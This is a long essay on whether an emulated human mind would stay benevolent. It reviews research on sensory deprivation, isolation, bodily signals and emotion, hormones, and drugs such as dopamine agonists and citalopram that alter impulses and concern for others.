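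Futuristika's *‘Superior’ brainwashing through sensory deprivation*, an unsigned web article, describes an experiment in which people who began with neutral views of Turkey spent 24 hours in a dark, silent cubicle and then heard a tape praising the country. Their attitudes moved about eight times as far as those of people who had been free to walk around the building. The article does not name the experiment, and the ratio alone doesn't show how large the change was. For example, if the unconfined group moved by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, the isolated group moved by about 0.8 points.

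It is also unclear how long the change lasted. Zubek still listed this as an open question in 1972, with the McGill students' two weeks as the main evidence that the change might last.

Isolation probably makes people easier to persuade because they have trouble thinking of objections and are so bored that they will listen to almost anything. The soldiers in the cubicles wanted to hear information even when it contradicted their beliefs.

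None of this shows that isolation changes anyone's values. A student who starts to believe in ghosts has a new belief but presumably cares about the same things as before. An attitude to Turks is closer to a value, because someone who thinks well of a group may care more about its members. But these were mild opinions about a distant country, which are probably much easier to change than a nurse's concern for dying children.

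A change of belief could still do a lot of harm. Suppose the transcribed nurse spends her first week sensing nothing but one operator's voice. The operator tells her that her charity is a fraud and that the people outside want to delete her. She might stop giving and start defending herself, even though she still cares about children. The experiments about Turks made people think better of strangers, but I see no obvious reason why the same method couldn't make them think worse.

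### The panic button

Critics suspected that volunteers had strange experiences because the way the experiments were set up led them to expect some. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe tested this with hardly any deprivation. Each volunteer sat alone for four hours in an ordinarily lit room with food, water and something to do. Beforehand, the experimenter took a medical history from half of them, asked them to sign a release form, and pointed out a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. He told the rest that they were a comparison group. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) says that the volunteers with the panic button reported many more distortions of perception and more trouble with their thoughts and emotions, including anxiety.

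Expectation can therefore produce some of the effects without any deprivation, but it is a less convincing explanation for all of them. Neither the McGill researchers nor their first students expected hallucinations. Students who wanted to please the experimenter might have ticked the boxes about ghosts that they thought he wanted, but this gave them no reason to go to the library two weeks later.

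When psychologists returned to the subject, their work drew the same criticism. Mason and Brady put 19 people in a dark, silent chamber for 15 minutes and gave them a panic button. After others objected, Daniel and colleagues replaced the button with a microphone and tested 36 people, half of whom were unusually prone to hallucinations. Each person spent 25 minutes in the chamber and 25 minutes alone in an empty office, then answered 48 questions about odd experiences, each scored from 0 to 3. The table gives the average total scores and the scores for some parts of the questionnaire.

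| | Prone: normal life | Prone: office | Prone: chamber | Not prone: normal life | Not prone: office | Not prone: chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd experiences | 37.0 | 36.8 | 49.3 | 13.8 | 19.9 | 27.1 |
| Distorted perception | 3.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Loss of pleasure | 9.2 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Delusional thinking | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
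| Paranoia | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Perception changed most. Paranoia hardly changed in either group, which is mildly encouraging, because people who grow suspicious of others may also become less kind to them. But 25 minutes is very short, and a questionnaire about strange experiences is a poor measure of how people treat others.

Daniel and Mason (2015), in *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, then tested whether people were simply agreeing with whatever the questions suggested. Among 46 participants, neither suggestibility nor a tendency to fantasise predicted the increase in odd experiences, but anxiety at the time and proneness to hallucinations both did. Daniel and Mason conclude that the changes in perception were genuine. They are probably right, although they had warned participants, as ethics required, that unusual sensory experiences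 were possible.

Expectation would matter for an emulation too. If a person had read for years that uploading drives people mad, their emulation would wake up believing it.

### People who pay for it

Flotation therapy is a much gentler descendant of Lilly's tank. People lie on their backs in shallow, very salty water, usually for about an hour. In 2018 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that fifty people with anxiety and stress-related disorders felt much less anxious after a single session. They did not compare floating with any other treatment, so some of the relief may have come from an hour's rest or from the hope of feeling better.

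The physical conditions are close to those of the old experiments, so the difference probably has a lot to do with the circumstances. Williams describes how Lilly and his colleague Jay Shurley had already begun to let the person in the tank control the session. People who float today chose to, know when it will end and can climb out.

An emulation without inputs might have none of these advantages. Without a simulated body, it would also have no heartbeat or breathing to notice, and noticing them may contribute to the calm of floating. In another study, Feinstein's group found that anxious people noticed their heartbeat and breathing more while floating than while watching a nature film.

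### Being alone

Most of these experiments removed company as well as sensation. Solitary confinement partly separates the two, because prisoners can see, hear and move, although they have very little to look at. Leach (2016), in *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, thinks the loss of company is often worse. He quotes Howard Rutledge, an American officer whom the North Vietnamese tortured and held alone, who said "there is still no torture worse than years of solitary confinement".

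According to Leach, almost every study of involuntary isolation lasting ten days or more has found psychological harm. In the first one to three weeks, prisoners are usually anxious and restless. After four to six weeks, they tend to become dejected and dependent and lose initiative. Some prisoners show all the symptoms and a few show none. Captors use isolation to weaken resistance and make a prisoner's personality easier to shape. In 1910, the Washington Supreme Court remarked that prisoners in solitary confinement confess more easily, whether or not the confession is true.

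Crews who spend the winter at polar stations have working senses and a few companions, and they have chosen to be there. Even so, many become depressed and irritable, sleep badly and withdraw from each other. Very few become clinically ill, and some say the winter did them good. A transcribed person in a small, unchanging group might become similarly irritable, however realistic their simulated surroundings were. But cold and months of darkness probably cause some of the trouble at the poles, and an emulation need not experience either.

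The harshest cases combine isolation with coercion. Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist at McGill, adapted Hebb's method for psychiatric patients. *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron* (Torbay, 2023) reports that Cameron kept some of them in sensory deprivation for up to 35 days, whereas none of Hebb's volunteers lasted more than six days. He also used drugs and hypnosis, and he played short recorded messages to patients for hours at a time to try to change how they thought. Many patients begged him to stop, and most ended up unable to function normally.

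Cameron damaged people but had much less success giving them new aims. One woman heard at least 25 hours of recordings with messages about giving up drink, some of them while she was on LSD. She later could not remember the messages and felt an urge to drink. Cameron combined isolation with so many other procedures that nobody can say how much of the harm came from isolation alone. Interrogators were also interested in isolation, and according to Canada's History, the methods used at Guantánamo Bay and Abu Ghraib reflected lessons from this research.

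In an emulation, operators could control sensation and company separately. They could give someone a beautiful simulated garden but nobody to talk to, or remove all their senses but let them regularly exchange messages with friends. Evidence from prisons suggests that the garden without company might be worse over several months, but no one has tested anything much like living with only messages. Operators could also decide whether the emulated person had any way to ask for the isolation to end.

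### Whether anyone became less kind

The experiments provide little evidence about benevolence. The McGill students became irritable with the experimenters, lost their tempers over small things and sometimes brooded over imagined injustices. The soldiers reported worry and anger. People who are bored and short of sleep behave in much the same way, and the effects seem to have passed.

Zubek's review covers thinking, persuasion, perception, body chemistry and how long people could endure isolation, but it has no section on how volunteers treated others afterwards. As far as I can tell, no one in this field tested whether volunteers would help a stranger or share their pay, both before isolation and a month after it.

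If a few days of sensory deprivation had made people cruel, someone would probably have noticed, because the McGill students had friends and families and the soldiers went back to the army after a three-day pass. A smaller loss of kindness could easily have gone unnoticed. If a student had become a little less willing to visit his grandmother, neither he nor Hebb would have connected it with the experiment.

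The experiments provide even less evidence about long isolation. An emulation running a thousand times faster than real time could experience more than ten days of isolation during a fifteen-minute fault. The studies of prisoners cover longer periods, but prison can make people bitter for many reasons besides isolation.

### What simulated senses would solve

One objection is that no sensible engineer would run an emulation without senses, and that most of this evidence would no longer apply to the nurse if she had a simulated body, a room with a window and some people to talk to. I think this is largely right. It also seems she would not need a perfect world, because exercise or meaningful things to see and hear reduced the problems with thinking even in people who were otherwise isolated.

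A camera that supplied only a grey haze might still be worse for her than no camera, because formless light and noise harmed thinking more than darkness and silence did. Engineers who could not yet provide proper vision might do better to leave the camera off and give her good hearing instead.

Losing a single sense can also disturb someone whose other senses work. Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, a doctoral thesis from Hebb's laboratory, collected medical reports of such cases. Some patients whose eyes were bandaged after cataract surgery became delirious a few nights later, and many of them saw patterns or faces. Most were old and had just had an operation, so the bandages may not have been the only cause. Doane also noted that damage to part of the visual field could cause mild hallucinations and change how the undamaged part worked. He argued from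 such cases that normal perception depends on a constant supply of varied signals.

Delay is another likely fault. People who hear their own voice about a fifth of a second late often slow down, stumble or repeat syllables. They can learn to cope with some delays, and an emulation that learned the way a brain does might too. A delay that kept changing would be harder to get used to, and conversation would be tiring for her and for the people she was talking to.

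Emulations have one protection that prisoners lack. Engineers could make the program pause whenever its inputs failed, and a paused emulation would experience no time. The nurse might notice only that the clock had jumped. Pausing would work for a fault that a computer can recognise, such as a camera that stops sending data, but not if the signals kept arriving and were subtly wrong, as they might be if engineers had misjudged how hunger or a held hand normally feels.

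## What the loss of the body does to feeling and motive

Small errors in how hunger or a held hand feels would annoy the transcribed nurse, but they would change her character only if it depends on such feelings. Many people think it does. Suppose she sits beside a frightened child. Her stomach tightens and her heart speeds up. She knows what pain is, she has needed help, and she knows that her body will fail one day. Her blood carries hormones that may help people bond with those they look after. According to the embodiment objection, her concern for the child is made of such things, or at least cannot last without them. On this view, an emulation that lacked them would still know that the child was frightened, but it would become indifferent, though not cruel.

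The objection combines two claims, that concern for others comes from having a body and that it needs a body to continue. The first may well be true. Human infants are helpless for years, and the cases of early brain injury suggest that children learn moral rules partly through feeling. But it doesn't follow that an adult needs a body to go on caring, just as a person doesn't need a teacher to go on speaking a language they have already learned.

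If a mind needs a body only while it learns to be kind, anyone trying to build a kind mind from nothing has a problem. But the nurse's brain would already have spent forty years in a body before the scan. Losing her body would threaten her kindness only if kindness still depends on a body after it has been learned.

This affects which people are worth studying. *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible*, a blog post, responds to a report that the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks nobody could upload a mind without somehow taking the body along. The post points out that people with a severed upper spinal cord remain the same people mentally. Surgeons also used to treat ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve where it reaches the stomach, without damaging patients' minds. A reader replied that these patients had already learned from the parts they lost, so people who never had the connections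 would be a better test. The reader is right about the claim about learning, but for the nurse, the right comparison is people who lose their bodily signals as adults.

Losing the body might also affect feeling and motive slowly. Habit and memory might sustain a person's concern for others for years before it faded, as someone's French fades when they have nobody to speak it with. A few days in a dark room would be too short to reveal such a change, but people live with paralysis for decades, so their experience could reveal it.

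### Feeling sorry because we cry

The best-known theory that ties emotion to the body dates from the 1880s, when William James and Carl Lange each proposed that a feeling is the perception of a bodily change. *From Emotions to Consciousness* quotes James as writing that "we feel sorry because we cry, angry because we strike". *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) divides the process into three steps: something makes the heart race or the legs run, the brain senses this, and the feeling follows. On this theory, a person without a body should have no emotions, or very faint ones.

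Rolls thinks the theory's major weakness is that it doesn't explain why some events trigger a bodily reaction and others don't. This is rather encouraging for the nurse. Her stomach tightens when she sees a frightened child but not when she sees a chair, so her brain must already treat the child's fear as important before her body reacts, and a faithful emulation would copy that response in the brain.

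*Embodied affectivity* reports another common criticism, that the theory neglects what emotions are about. The nurse's heart may race much the same way whether she is afraid for the child or has just run upstairs. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in the 1920s that cats still behaved emotionally after surgeons had removed their whole sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart and prepares the body for action. But a cat may hiss without feeling angry, so the cats' behavior does not settle whether the feeling survived.

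James was also explaining feelings, which the nurse could lose without losing her values. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis threatens her values more directly because it is about choices. He proposed that when a choice turns out badly, the brain links the bodily reaction to that kind of choice. When a similar choice comes up, the reaction returns as a gut feeling and steers the person away before they have reasoned about it. If decency works like this, a nurse without a body might know every rule and still choose badly, like the patients with damage to the vmPFC.

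The main evidence comes from a card game called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks, two of which pay more at first but lose money in the end. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and avoided the bad decks before they could explain why. Patients with vmPFC damage did not sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks.

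Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 and asked players more detailed questions. They found that players who chose well usually knew by then which decks were better, so the sweating may have resulted from that knowledge rather than substituting for it. The vmPFC patients are also a poor test of whether the body is necessary, because their injuries are in the brain and could have impaired both the sweating and the choices.

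Damasio also allows for an "as-if body loop", in which the brain imitates a bodily reaction without involving the body. This makes his theory hard to refute, since a paralysed person who chooses well might be using the loop. It also makes the theory less worrying for emulation, because copying the brain would copy the loop too.

### Twenty-five men with spinal injuries

A complete break in the spinal cord stops most signals between the brain and the body below the break. Hohmann, a paraplegic psychologist at an American veterans' hospital, used such injuries to test the James-Lange theory of emotion in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). He interviewed 25 men, half of whom had lived with their injuries for 11 years or more, and asked each to compare particular emotional experiences from before and after his injury.

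| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Emotion overall | 21 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Men with higher spinal injuries, who had lost more of the signals from their bodies, generally reported weaker fear, anger and sexual feeling. One man with a broken neck dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could barely reach it, and was surprised that he wasn't afraid. Another still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, but called it "a mental kind of anger". He did this partly so that people wouldn't take advantage of him.

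Hohmann used "sentimentality" to mean crying or choking up at goodbyes, in church or during a touching film. He had not planned to ask about it, but the men kept bringing it up. He thought it might be a sign of mild, lasting depression, or that adjusting to the injury had made the men more sensitive to tenderness and sympathy. Of the feelings he studied, sentimentality is the closest to compassion, and it is the only one that clearly grew stronger. If losing bodily signals made people care less about others, the men would presumably have cried less, though crying at a film is not the same as benevolence.

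The men's remarks about sex reveal more about their motives. One had cheated on two wives and no longer wanted to cheat on the third. Sex, he said, "would be meaningless unless I really cared for the person". Another had lost interest and explained, "I guess I've never really cared about anyone but myself". The physical drive had weakened in both men, and any remaining motive for sex seems to have depended on what else they cared about. The nurse and her brother might differ in the same way after losing their bodies.

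Hohmann's method had serious faults. He and a colleague already expected to find weaker emotions, and the men had to remember feelings from as long as 17 years earlier. His own disability probably made some of the men more candid, since they admitted misleading a previous interviewer so that he would not think them odd. But it may also have made it easier for them to agree with him.

### Studies that did not find the loss

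In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991), Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues tried to do better. Trained assistants interviewed 37 patients in the Netherlands, who chose from lists of statements about each experience. Some statements were bodily ("My hands were shaky") and some were mental, such as wanting comfort. This let the researchers score experiences from before and after the injury separately.

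Twenty-three patients could remember two comparable frights, one from before the injury and one from after. Their average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. Among the 32 who could compare two episodes of anger, neither score changed significantly. The patients also rated how five emotions had changed in strength, speed, duration and frequency. On 18 of these 20 scales, the average rating indicated more emotion after the injury. The 14 patients with neck injuries should have lost the most emotion, but their average ratings also indicated an increase on 16 of the scales.

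These patients also relied on memory, though over a shorter time, since their injuries were about five years old on average. Some of them had kept more sensation than Hohmann's men. A newly disabled person also has more to fear, so stronger fear might hide some loss of feeling. Even so, it is hard to see how patients with broken necks could report more emotion if emotion were simply the perception of the body.

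Moro, Beccherle and colleagues (2023), in *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes*, reviewed 59 studies and found the results on emotion inconsistent. They name six later studies, including Bermond's, that do not fit the early ones, but they still suspect that spinal injury causes subtle emotional changes that interviews miss. Some evidence for this comes from Pistoia and colleagues, who found that people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening or angry scenes (discussed in Lucci, Sablone and Nista, *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, 2016).

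### Other people's pain

Fear and anger are only indirectly relevant to kindness. Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues (2019) tested empathy itself in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, apparently for the first time in such patients. They expected the injury to reduce empathy. Twenty patients and 20 healthy people of similar age and education looked at photographs of people in pleasant, neutral and distressing scenes, and rated how strongly they felt about the person and how aroused the picture made them.

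The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. On a questionnaire, the patients scored higher for taking another person's point of view, averaging 24.6 against 21.2. Guadagni and colleagues think patients may rely more on working out what others feel and less on sharing it. With only 20 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of empathy.

Patients with older injuries also responded less to pleasant and neutral pictures. A slow fading of concern could produce this pattern, but the study does not report the same link for distressing pictures, where a loss of compassion ought to show most clearly. It also compared different patients at one time and did not follow anyone over the years.

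Moro and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people watched videos of something painful happening to a hand or foot. Patients with spinal injuries described the pain much as other people did, but they frowned and sweated less. An emulation with a poor body might likewise sincerely report sympathy that its body hardly showed. Neither study tested whether patients would do anything to help.

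### Locked in

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their lives. The scale ran from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the stroke. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 rated their lives at zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

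Those 47 people are 72% of those who gave usable answers but only 28% of those invited. The true share of happy members could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone without a usable answer was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think unhappy people were less likely to reply. Helpers had to write down the answers, which may also have discouraged complaints. Only about half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. About two-thirds of the 65 lived at home, about two-thirds had a partner, and just over half had recovered some speech.

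The survey shows that some people who can barely move still find life good, but it did not measure how kind they were. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may be those who changed their "needs and values" to suit their condition, and that the unhappy patients may have been unable to do so. If that change includes caring less about other people, contentment would be a bad sign in a transcribed person. Most of the change is probably less worrying, such as giving up an ambition to climb mountains.

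Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who dictated a memoir by blinking one eye, is one good example of concern for others. He founded the association whose members took part in the survey. He died after little more than a year of being locked in, so his case provides no evidence about slow change.

### A body that stops reacting

In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that usually begins in middle age or later, the nerves that adjust heartbeat, blood pressure and sweating gradually stop working. Patients can still move and feel, but they may faint when they stand up, and their bodies hardly react to a shock. If gut feelings guide decent behaviour, these patients should behave rather like people with vmPFC damage.

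*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (Heims, Mathias and colleagues, 2004) compared patients with pure autonomic failure to healthy people on tests that included the Iowa gambling task and understanding what other people think. The researchers concluded that the patients could manage without feedback from the body. This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that an adult needs gut feelings to choose well, but the numbers of patients are inevitably small. *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, a pilot study by Heims, Critchley and colleagues, had 14.

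A later study by some of the same researchers, however, found that people with autonomic failure scored somewhat lower than healthy people on a questionnaire about emotional empathy (Chauhan, Mathias and Critchley, 2008). The patients could also have scored lower because their illness made them tired or unhappy. Both findings may be right, and losing bodily reactions may weaken sympathy but leave judgement largely unchanged.

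Healthy people also differ in interoception, the sensing of the body's inner state. Richard Piech and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who were better at noticing their own heartbeats gave more money away. But training people to notice their heartbeats did not make them more generous, so some other trait might make people both attentive to their bodies and generous. Korean researchers also found in 2025 that people more aware of their bodies made moral choices closer to the majority's, which could mean that they have better intuitions or only that they conform more. People with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying their own feelings, approve more often of harming one person to save several, apparently because they feel less concern for the victim. Many of them have healthy nerves, so the cause may be in how their brains handle bodily signals, which an emulation would copy.

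### What these patients still have

None of these people has lost everything that an emulation without a body would lose.

| | Sensation from the body | Movement | Automatic reactions | Blood and hormones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High spinal injury | Mostly lost below the neck | Lost below the neck | Partly lost | Kept |
| Locked-in syndrome | Usually kept | Almost all lost | Mostly kept | Kept |
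| Pure autonomic failure | Mostly kept | Kept | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Emulation without a body | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The vagus nerve does not run through the spinal cord, so even someone with a broken neck still gets signals from the heart, lungs and gut. *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems* proposes a theory that ties consciousness to the rhythms of the organs, but acknowledges that people with the highest neck injuries still think and feel emotion. These cases are compatible with the theory partly because the injury does not completely cut the brain off from the organs.

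If any one of the four columns is enough to sustain compassion, each group of patients would seem almost normal, but an emulation that lost all four would lose its compassion. Studies of one loss at a time cannot rule this out. Neither can the blog post's remark that somebody has lost each part of the body except the brain and stayed the same person, because different people lost different parts.

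Paralysed people also have carers who feed them, wash them and usually talk to them, and many have families who loved them before the injury. This gives them reasons to care about others that an emulation alone on a server would lack. On the other hand, engineers could give an emulation a simulated body, and even a crude one would put something in each of the columns.

### Hormones

Blood is the one thing all these patients keep, and it carries hormones to the brain. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, says an emulation needs a model of the body that includes the chemicals that affect the brain. They expected body chemistry to be complicated but simpler than the brain, unless the model had to include how proteins interact. They called a simulated body adequate if the person can function with it, and convincing if it feels like the original. An adequate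 body could still change what the person is like.

Oxytocin, which is involved in birth, breastfeeding and bonding, is the popular candidate for a hormone of kindness. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Thirteen of the 29 men given oxytocin handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo. Two years later Paul Zak and colleagues reported that oxytocin made people 80% more generous when they proposed how to split a sum with someone who could refuse the offer. Oxytocin made no difference when the other person had to accept whatever they got, which is closer to plain giving.

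The result on trust has not replicated well. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues reported no overall effect when they repeated the experiment with 677 participants. Other attempts had also failed, and it is uncertain how much of the spray reaches the brain.

A small study by Zak and colleagues found that men given testosterone made less generous offers, but in a 2010 study by Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues, women given testosterone made fairer offers than women given a placebo. Women who believed they had taken testosterone, whether or not they had, made less fair offers. Testosterone has a reputation for making people selfish, so expectation may matter here as it did in the sensory deprivation experiments.

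These experiments change one hormone slightly for an hour or two, so they reveal little about having none. Medicine provides better examples. Men with advanced prostate cancer often take drugs that remove almost all their testosterone for years. They usually lose sexual desire and often become tired or low, but doctors do not warn families that the men will stop caring about them. People whose thyroid fails can become slow, depressed and uninterested in things they used to love. A daily tablet usually restores them, although it supplies the hormone much less precisely than a healthy gland does. This suggests that an emulation might need only roughly the right level of some hormones, not a simulation of the organs that make them.

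### Hunger, tiredness and death

Hunger, thirst, tiredness and the fear of injury would disappear from an emulation unless engineers put them in. They might be among the easier things to simulate, since a program could send the brain the signals of an empty stomach without modelling a meal. Whether engineers should include them depends partly on how they affect kindness, and they seem to do more harm than good, at least when severe.

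In 1944 and 1945, 36 American conscientious objectors volunteered to be half-starved for about six months so that doctors could learn how to help famine victims. They were presumably more benevolent than most people, but as they lost weight they became irritable and withdrawn, and thought about food constantly. Losing sleep has a similar effect. Eti Ben Simon and colleagues found in 2022 that people were less willing to help others after a night without sleep, and that American charitable donations fell by about a tenth in the week after the clocks went forward. An emulated nurse who never got tired might be more patient at four in the morning than the original was.

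Most people who give to famine relief have never starved, and their concern can hardly depend on occasionally missing lunch. This weakens the argument that emulations should keep some bodily needs in order to understand what others lack.

An emulated person with a stored copy need not fear accidents, and might come to treat death as a technical fault. Some psychologists have argued that awareness of death shapes much of what people value, including their loyalty to their own culture. In their best-known experiments, people write about their own deaths, and researchers then measure how strongly they defend their country. A project involving 21 laboratories failed to find that writing about death strengthened this defence. That is evidence against a strong effect from brief reminders of death, but not against an effect from knowing throughout life that one will die. Emulations would still be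 mortal, because someone could delete every copy.

### Whether compassion requires being able to suffer

Pain is the best remaining case for the embodiment objection. If the nurse could no longer be hurt, she might no longer understand why it matters when other people are hurt.

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2006. These people rated written descriptions of injuries as less painful than other people did. They also reacted less to videos of accidents that left out the victim's face and cries. But they recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did. How much pain they saw in a face depended strongly on how empathetic they were, which was not true of the comparison group. They seemed to use general sympathy to make up for never having felt pain themselves.

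Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, has felt almost no pain, fear or anxiety in her life. She became a teacher and later worked with people with severe disabilities, and the doctors who studied her found her cheerful and kind. One case shows only that a person can be compassionate with almost no suffering, but that is enough to contradict the claim that compassion requires it.

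The transcribed nurse would have an advantage over all of them, because she would remember what pain was like. She might misjudge kinds of pain that she had never had, or that do not show in a face, and after a century of subjective time her memories might mean little to her. Engineers could let her feel pain now and then to keep those memories fresh. Even if they didn't, she could still suffer grief, loneliness and humiliation, since these do not need an injured body.

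## What drugs and brain stimulation show about adjusting a mind

Losing a body would take signals away from the nurse's brain, whereas an edit would change how her brain processes the signals it gets. Treatment with drugs or electrodes is the nearest thing to an edit today. A drug can act mainly on one chemical system, its effects often fade after the last dose, and the patient has usually agreed to take it. In these respects, taking a drug is closer than permanent damage to changing a setting in a working mind. But the drug reaches receptors all over the brain, so it is much less precise than an edit could be.

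### A treatment for stiffness

People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that supply dopamine to the parts of the brain that control movement, so they become slow, stiff and shaky. Many move better when they take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. But the brain also uses dopamine to learn which actions bring rewards, and some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

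Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada to find out how common this is. They picked patients at random during scheduled clinic visits, and a manufacturer supported the work, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. MDedge reported these results from a conference:

| Current problem | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
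|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

If the drugs explain the whole difference, about one in ten patients on an agonist has a compulsion because of it. A single interview can't establish that the patient started the drug before the compulsion began, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more inclined to gamble anyway. But Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found similar rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% with agonists and 6.9% without, and compulsions became more common among agonist users over two years.

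A French team followed 411 patients and found that about 45% developed such a disorder within five years. The figure may be high partly because the team relied on one item in a standard rating scale. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* reports that the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and that the compulsions gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. How reliably they go away is less certain, since Kon, Ueno and colleagues knew of only four earlier reports on remission when they wrote *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (2018).

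None of these surveys measured how patients treated other people, so they are better evidence about impulses than about values. A man who loses his family's savings at a casino may love his family as much as before. The surveys still give reason for caution about edits. If engineers strengthened the transcribed nurse's dopamine signals to loosen her stiff simulated hands, she might start betting the money she used to send to the malaria charity. An edit confined to the circuits for movement would be safer, but only if the engineers knew what else those circuits do. Doctors had prescribed the newer agonists for several years before anyone connected them with gambling.

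### Who notices

In *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2025), Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues sent questionnaires to 170 Swedish patients who had mentioned compulsive behaviour on a routine form. Forty-three sent usable answers and described behaviour that was new or had become worse since treatment began. Twenty-four of them (56%) had themselves noticed a link with their medicine. Twenty-one had told clinic staff about the problem, and staff had asked only six about it. The researchers also searched the hospital records of 170 patients and found no mention of compulsive behaviour in 124.

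So nearly half of the 43 had not connected the change with the drug. They all knew their behaviour had changed, because that was how they came to be in the study. Nobody knows how many other patients changed without realising it.

Relatives do not always notice more than patients do. In an earlier Swiss study of 64 patients, caregivers reported more compulsive sexual behaviour than the patients did. But *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent difference between patients' and caregivers' reports in 42 Scandinavian pairs. Five patients scored above the cut-off for a disorder on the main questionnaire, and only two of their caregivers agreed. The other three patients had reported compulsive sexual behaviour, which is fairly easy to hide. One caregiver reported a disorder in a patient who had not reported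 one.

Some patients know what they are doing and see nothing wrong with it. The review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* reports that many do not regard their compulsions as a problem, while others hide them out of shame. An edited nurse who approved of her gambling could describe it accurately if asked, without thinking to report it as a fault.

### The price of an electric shock

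In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues tested whether drugs change people's willingness to hurt a stranger. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. They gave 86 others either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, another chemical messenger. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

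Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks. Sometimes the shocks were for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. A computer carried out one of the choices at the end, and neither the stranger nor the experimenters learned what anyone had chosen. The researchers described the choices with a formula, which looks like this without its adjustment for people's dislike of losses:

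value of accepting = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 will give up a great deal of money to prevent a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

Volunteers on the placebo valued avoiding a shock at 35p for themselves and 44p for the stranger, so they were slightly more careful with the stranger's pain than with their own. Citalopram raised these values to 60p and 73p. Over the whole session, people who had taken it chose 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger.

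On citalopram, people gave up more real money to spare others from shocks, even when nobody was watching. But the drug raised the price they put on their own pain just as much, so it may have made them more averse to harm of any kind rather than kinder. The difference matters when helping has a high cost to the helper. In the earlier model of helping, the nurse's choice depends on her warmth minus the cost to herself. Suppose an edit multiplied both by 1.7, roughly what citalopram did to the price of a shock. She would help 91% of the time instead of 80% at a cost of 1, but only 26% instead of 35% at a cost of 3. Engineers who tested her only on small favours would see her helping more and miss that she helps less when the cost is high.

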